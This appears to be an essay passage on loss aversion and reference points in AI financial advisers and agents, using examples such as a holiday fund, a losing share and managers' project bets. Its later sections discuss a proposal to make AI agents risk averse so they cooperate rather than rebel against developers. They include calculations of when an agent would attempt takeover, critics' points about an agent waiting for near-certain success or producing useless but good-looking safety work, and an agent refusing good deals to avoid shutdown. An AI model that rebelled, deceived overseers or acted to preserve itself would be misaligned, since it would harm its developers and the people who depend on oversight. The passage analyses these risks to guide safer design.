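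Reck and Seibold (2026) address the disagreement about felt losses in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence* by separating two effects of moving a reference point. The direct effect is that the same outcome becomes better or worse for the person relative to the new point. The behavioural effect comes from the person choosing differently. Which effect counts towards welfare depends on whether reference dependence is a bias or a genuine preference. Reck and Seibold called this question "the central normative ambiguity" in a 2021 draft.

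If loss aversion is a genuine preference, the loss a person feels from a change matters. The effect of a small change on their behaviour hardly matters, because they were already making the best choice by their own standard. If loss aversion is a bias, the felt loss doesn't count, but the effect on behaviour does, because the person was choosing badly and may now choose better or worse.

Reck and Seibold applied this to German workers, who tend to treat the normal retirement age as a reference point. They found that small increases in that age improved welfare, but financial incentives to retire later had ambiguous effects. An analyst can therefore sometimes recommend a change without first deciding whether people are biased.

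Suppose a brokerage assistant shows a client what a share is worth today and gives the purchase price only on request. If the client's reference point falls from the $100 purchase price to the current $80, the client no longer sees a $20 loss and has one less reason to hold a share they would not buy now. This looks like an improvement on either interpretation, but it may not be one, because in Reck and Seibold's analysis the sign of each effect depends on the exact form of the preferences. The assistant should also tell the client about the change, since an adviser who secretly picks someone's reference point is manipulating them.

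Robert Sugden, in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), would judge arrangements by the opportunities they give people to get what they want, even if their wants change with the context. He rejects the search for what people would want if they made no errors, and doubts that each person has a perfectly rational inner chooser beneath their psychology. On this view, an agent should make good options easy to take and leave the choice to its user.

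Sugden's position is most convincing when the user understands the options. It is less helpful to an assistant asked "What should I do?", because the assistant has to choose what to put first and how to word it. The position also does not justify withholding a cost that the user has not noticed.

### A holiday fund and a losing share

Someone who keeps $3,000 in a holiday fund at 2% a year while owing $3,000 on a credit card at 20% earns $60 a year in interest and pays $600.

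| Plan | Interest earned | Interest paid | Net cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the fund and the debt | $60 | $600 | $540 |
| Keep $500 and repay $2,500 | $10 | $100 | $90 |
| Use the whole fund to repay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Judged by outcomes, repaying is clearly better. If the card stays open, the person can borrow the $3,000 back when the holiday comes and will have saved the interest until then.

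The self-control defence depends on how likely the person is, after emptying the fund to clear the card, to run up another $3,000 of debt on things they later regret. If those purchases were worth nothing to them, a chance above 18% of this happening within the year (540/3,000) would justify keeping the fund. If they valued the purchases at half their price, the chance would have to exceed 36%. Such chances are plausible for someone who has struggled with a card before, but high for someone whose debt came from one car repair.

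An agent can also preserve the holiday goal while using the cash to repay the card now. Moving $250 a month into a new holiday fund would then rebuild the $3,000 in a year. Holding back $500 would give up only $90 of the $540 and leave some money for an emergency in case the bank cuts the card's limit.

Asking whether the person would borrow $3,000 at 20% to open a savings account that pays 2% may help them see the decision differently. Someone who says no but keeps the fund has given conflicting answers about the same financial position. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, the agent could set aside the decision to keep the fund if the person did not know that it costs them $540 a year. If they did know, and say that the fund is the only money they never touch, the agent has no good reason to insist.

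The losing share is a weaker case for correction. In the earlier example, a share bought for $100 now trades at $80 and is equally likely to rise or fall by $20. Keeping it is worth $80 on average, the same as selling it, so an investor's refusal to sell may be a clear example of the disposition effect and still cost nothing on average.

Keeping a share bought for $100 and now worth $80 can hurt an investor who has too much money in one company or a better use for the $80. It can also mean missing a tax saving. Where the tax rules let investors set losses against gains, selling would realize a $20 loss, which saves $3 per share at a 15% tax rate. An agent should check these facts before telling an investor that keeping the share is a mistake.

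If the investor would buy the share today with $80 in cash, they have a reason to hold it that does not involve the purchase price. If not, the purchase price is probably why they have not sold. Selling may be painful, but they are already $20 poorer, and waiting could make the loss larger. The pain may be a reason to sell gradually, or to let the agent sell under a rule agreed in advance.

To correct the investor, an agent must also be free of the opposite bias. In the earlier tests, the 2024 and 2025 models sold losing investments far more readily than winning ones. If one of them made the decision, it would still depend on past prices, but in the opposite direction.

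### When the agent simulates people

A company might use a model to predict whether a new warning will stop investors from selling in a panic. An agent that always maximized expected value would be useless for this because it would never sell in a panic. The premise about serving someone's interests doesn't apply in a simulation, so the model should reproduce people's errors as accurately as it can.

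A simulator should be judged against data on the people it simulates. Researchers disagree about the value of human λ, so training a simulator to match the textbook 2.25 could make it less accurate than one with hardly any loss aversion. Developers also have to keep the simulated attitudes out of the advice a model gives. GPT-4 behaved differently when simulating people than when advising them in tests by Ross and colleagues, so some separation is possible.

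### When the agent advises or acts for a person

Ross (2024), in *Examining LLMs in Economic Settings*, proposed the term "economic alignment" for the part of AI alignment that asks which human preferences a model's economic decisions should include. This is a better question than whether a model is human-like or rational, because it allows different answers for different preferences. But the term doesn't answer the question, and applying it requires reliable measurements of models' preferences. Ross's thesis, from May 2024, reports that the models were generally more loss averse than people, while the paper Ross published with Kim and Lo that August reports that they were less loss averse than people. If the second result is right, a developer who reduced the models' loss aversion because of the first would have moved them further from human behavior.

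Ross and colleagues write that models used for economic decisions should be immune to harmful biases, but that which biases are harmful depends on the user. Someone saving for retirement may need more risk aversion than someone with a spare $100. They also mention a proposal by Lo and Ross that financial advisers built on language models should build rapport by matching a client's emotions in some respects and counterbalancing them in others. This could help a frightened client listen. It could also let a model make its preferred choice feel right, so the client should be able to see the numbers separately from the reassurance.

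Marks and Vollberg describe the choice as a dilemma with no neutral answer. An agent that maximises expected value will take bets that its user finds unacceptable. An agent that relies on its own ratings of feelings will favour gains in a way that people do not. An agent that follows the user's preferences will not always choose rationally.

The dilemma is less severe if the agent separates preferences that depend on wording from those that don't. A wish never to fall below $200,000 is the same under every wording, so the agent can follow it consistently. If a preference reverses when the agent restates the options, the agent has no clear instruction to follow and should show the user both versions and ask. Asking takes time, and nobody wants to answer such questions about every purchase, so it suits large decisions and general policies better than small decisions.

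Developers' published guidelines support a similar approach. In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic asks Claude to care about people's long-term wellbeing while respecting their right to make decisions about their own lives. Claude should generally favour a person's autonomy when a legal activity would endanger only them. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI tells its models to mention briefly when a request seems to conflict with the user's longer-term goals, and then to respect the user's decision. Under either document, a model should tell the owner of the holiday fund about the $540 and then help with whichever plan they choose.

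Respecting a user's decision means less if the model's wording produced that decision. Wording can also sway the advice models give, so a model meant to leave the choice to the user should state the chances of both success and failure, along with the amounts the user could end up with.

Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) notes that a chatbot affects the world mainly through people who decide what to do with its answers, whereas an agent acts by itself. A user can ignore a recommendation to sell but may learn of an agent's sale only afterwards. A model that only advises can therefore challenge a user's reference point freely, but an agent that can trade should first get clear instructions about which kinds of loss it may accept.

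### When the money belongs to an organisation

Organisations have less reason to share an individual's dislike of small losses. In *Misbehaving* (2015), Thaler describes 23 managers at one company who each considered a project with an even chance of earning $2 million or losing $1 million, which is Samuelson's bet at 10,000 times the stakes. Only three would have accepted it, because a failure would have counted against them personally. The chief executive wanted all 23 projects. If their results were independent, they would earn $11.5 million on average and lose money overall less than 5% of the time.

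An agent in a manager's place should judge the projects together, as the chief executive would. The case for this is weaker if the projects could all fail for the same reason, such as a recession, or if a single loss could bankrupt the company. An agent should also respect a reference point such as the cash a hospital must keep to pay its nurses.

The way a company runs its agents may give them a version of the managers' problem. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents Under Resource Constraints*, a 2025 conference paper, analyses agents whose work ends when their resources run out. Such an agent can become more cautious or more reckless than the person it works for would like, because the two face different limits. Suppose a company gives each of 50 purchasing agents $1,000 and shuts down any that spends it all. An agent might refuse a good $900 deal to stay in operation, though the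 company could easily bear the loss. The refusal would look like loss aversion, but the company would fix it by changing the shutdown rule.

### When the agent has resources of its own

So far, the alternative to human-like choices has mostly been something close to maximizing expected value. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, in their report for Forethought, defend a third option for agents that control their own money or computing time. They want developers to make these agents much more risk averse than people, in case the agents turn out to have harmful goals.

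Suppose an agent thinks that a rebellion against its developers has a 50% chance of gaining it enormous resources and otherwise leaves it with nothing. If it cooperates, it sees a 51% chance that the developers will pay it as promised and a 49% chance that they will pay nothing. A risk-neutral agent would want more than half the universe to cooperate. Thornley and MacAskill's example agent has the same constant absolute risk aversion that Dhoot and colleagues used as a training target. Adding 1 to that utility function gives $0 a utility of zero and sets the upper limit at 1, so the agent cooperates for a payment x if

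0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.50

This holds when x is above 100 × ln 51, or about $393, so an offer of $394 is enough. If the agent discounts future money at 10% a year, that comes to about 10 cents a day. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying far more, partly as a margin for error and partly because future AI systems may deserve fair pay.

The exact degree of risk aversion matters less than it might seem. An agent 10,000 times less risk averse would need about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be a bargain for very capable work. Too much risk aversion is a different problem, because an extremely cautious agent would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than earn $394 with a 51% chance of payment.

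Preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe is the kind of choice that Rabin called absurd, and Thornley and MacAskill accept that it seems unwise. But they argue that it is consistent, so an intelligent agent would have no obvious reason to abandon it. Samuelson's theorem even becomes an advantage, because nobody can persuade the agent to take a risk by offering many at once. The example agent would pay about $36 to avoid one of Samuelson's flips and about $3,550 to avoid all 100.

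Human-like reference points could be dangerous in an AI agent that receives payments. If the agent expected $1,000 and received $394, it might count the payment as a loss and gamble to recover the difference, as prospect theory predicts for people. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion would accept the same gambles whichever amount it received.

The same attitude would be disastrous for a client's savings, so the proposal depends on keeping the agent's own resources separate from other people's. Thornley and MacAskill compare the agent to a hedge fund trader, who may be careful with personal savings but earns bonuses for taking worthwhile risks with the fund. Experiments already show some separation. When Dhoot and colleagues trained Gemma 4 31B to be risk averse about its own resources, its choices about a user's money hardly changed.

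In an online discussion of the Forethought report, one critic objected that payment can buy only work that developers can evaluate, so a paid agent might produce safety research that looks good but is useless. Thornley's answer is to promise a bonus once people can judge the work. That would help if the agent expects the developers to survive, keep their word and eventually understand what it did. Those are large assumptions, but the agent needs to think them only slightly more likely than a successful rebellion.

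Others argued that cautious agents would just wait until a takeover was nearly certain to succeed. The scheme does stop working at that point. An agent sure of a salary worth $800 in total would rebel only if it put its chance of success above 99.97%, but a sufficiently powerful agent might be that confident. Thornley replied that developers could gain a great deal from the scheme before then, including honest evidence of an agent's real goals.

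Critics answered that a failed takeover attempt would persuade the public far better than a confession bought with a small payment, so risk-neutral agents would be more useful as a warning. Thornley responds that a risk-neutral agent would not attempt a takeover unless it had some real chance of success, perhaps more than 1%. One of these critics still thought developers should probably prefer risk-averse agents.

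Risk aversion could also make an agent disobedient. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that a risk-averse agent whose only goal is human welfare might refuse any instruction that slightly raised the chance of a catastrophe, or even try to end humanity to rule out a worse fate. They advise developers not to combine this kind of risk aversion with unconstrained welfare maximisation, and consider it better suited to agents that follow instructions within fixed limits.

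A commenter on the Forethought report raised the more basic objection that developers who could reliably instil risk aversion could instil good goals instead and would not need the precaution. Thornley and MacAskill think risk aversion is easier to instil, because developers can calculate the right answer to every training gamble and many different degrees of caution would be safe enough. Training experiments so far have worked in some models but not others, which only partly supports their view. No one can safely offer a model a real chance to take over the world, so people can only argue about whether its caution would hold in that situation.
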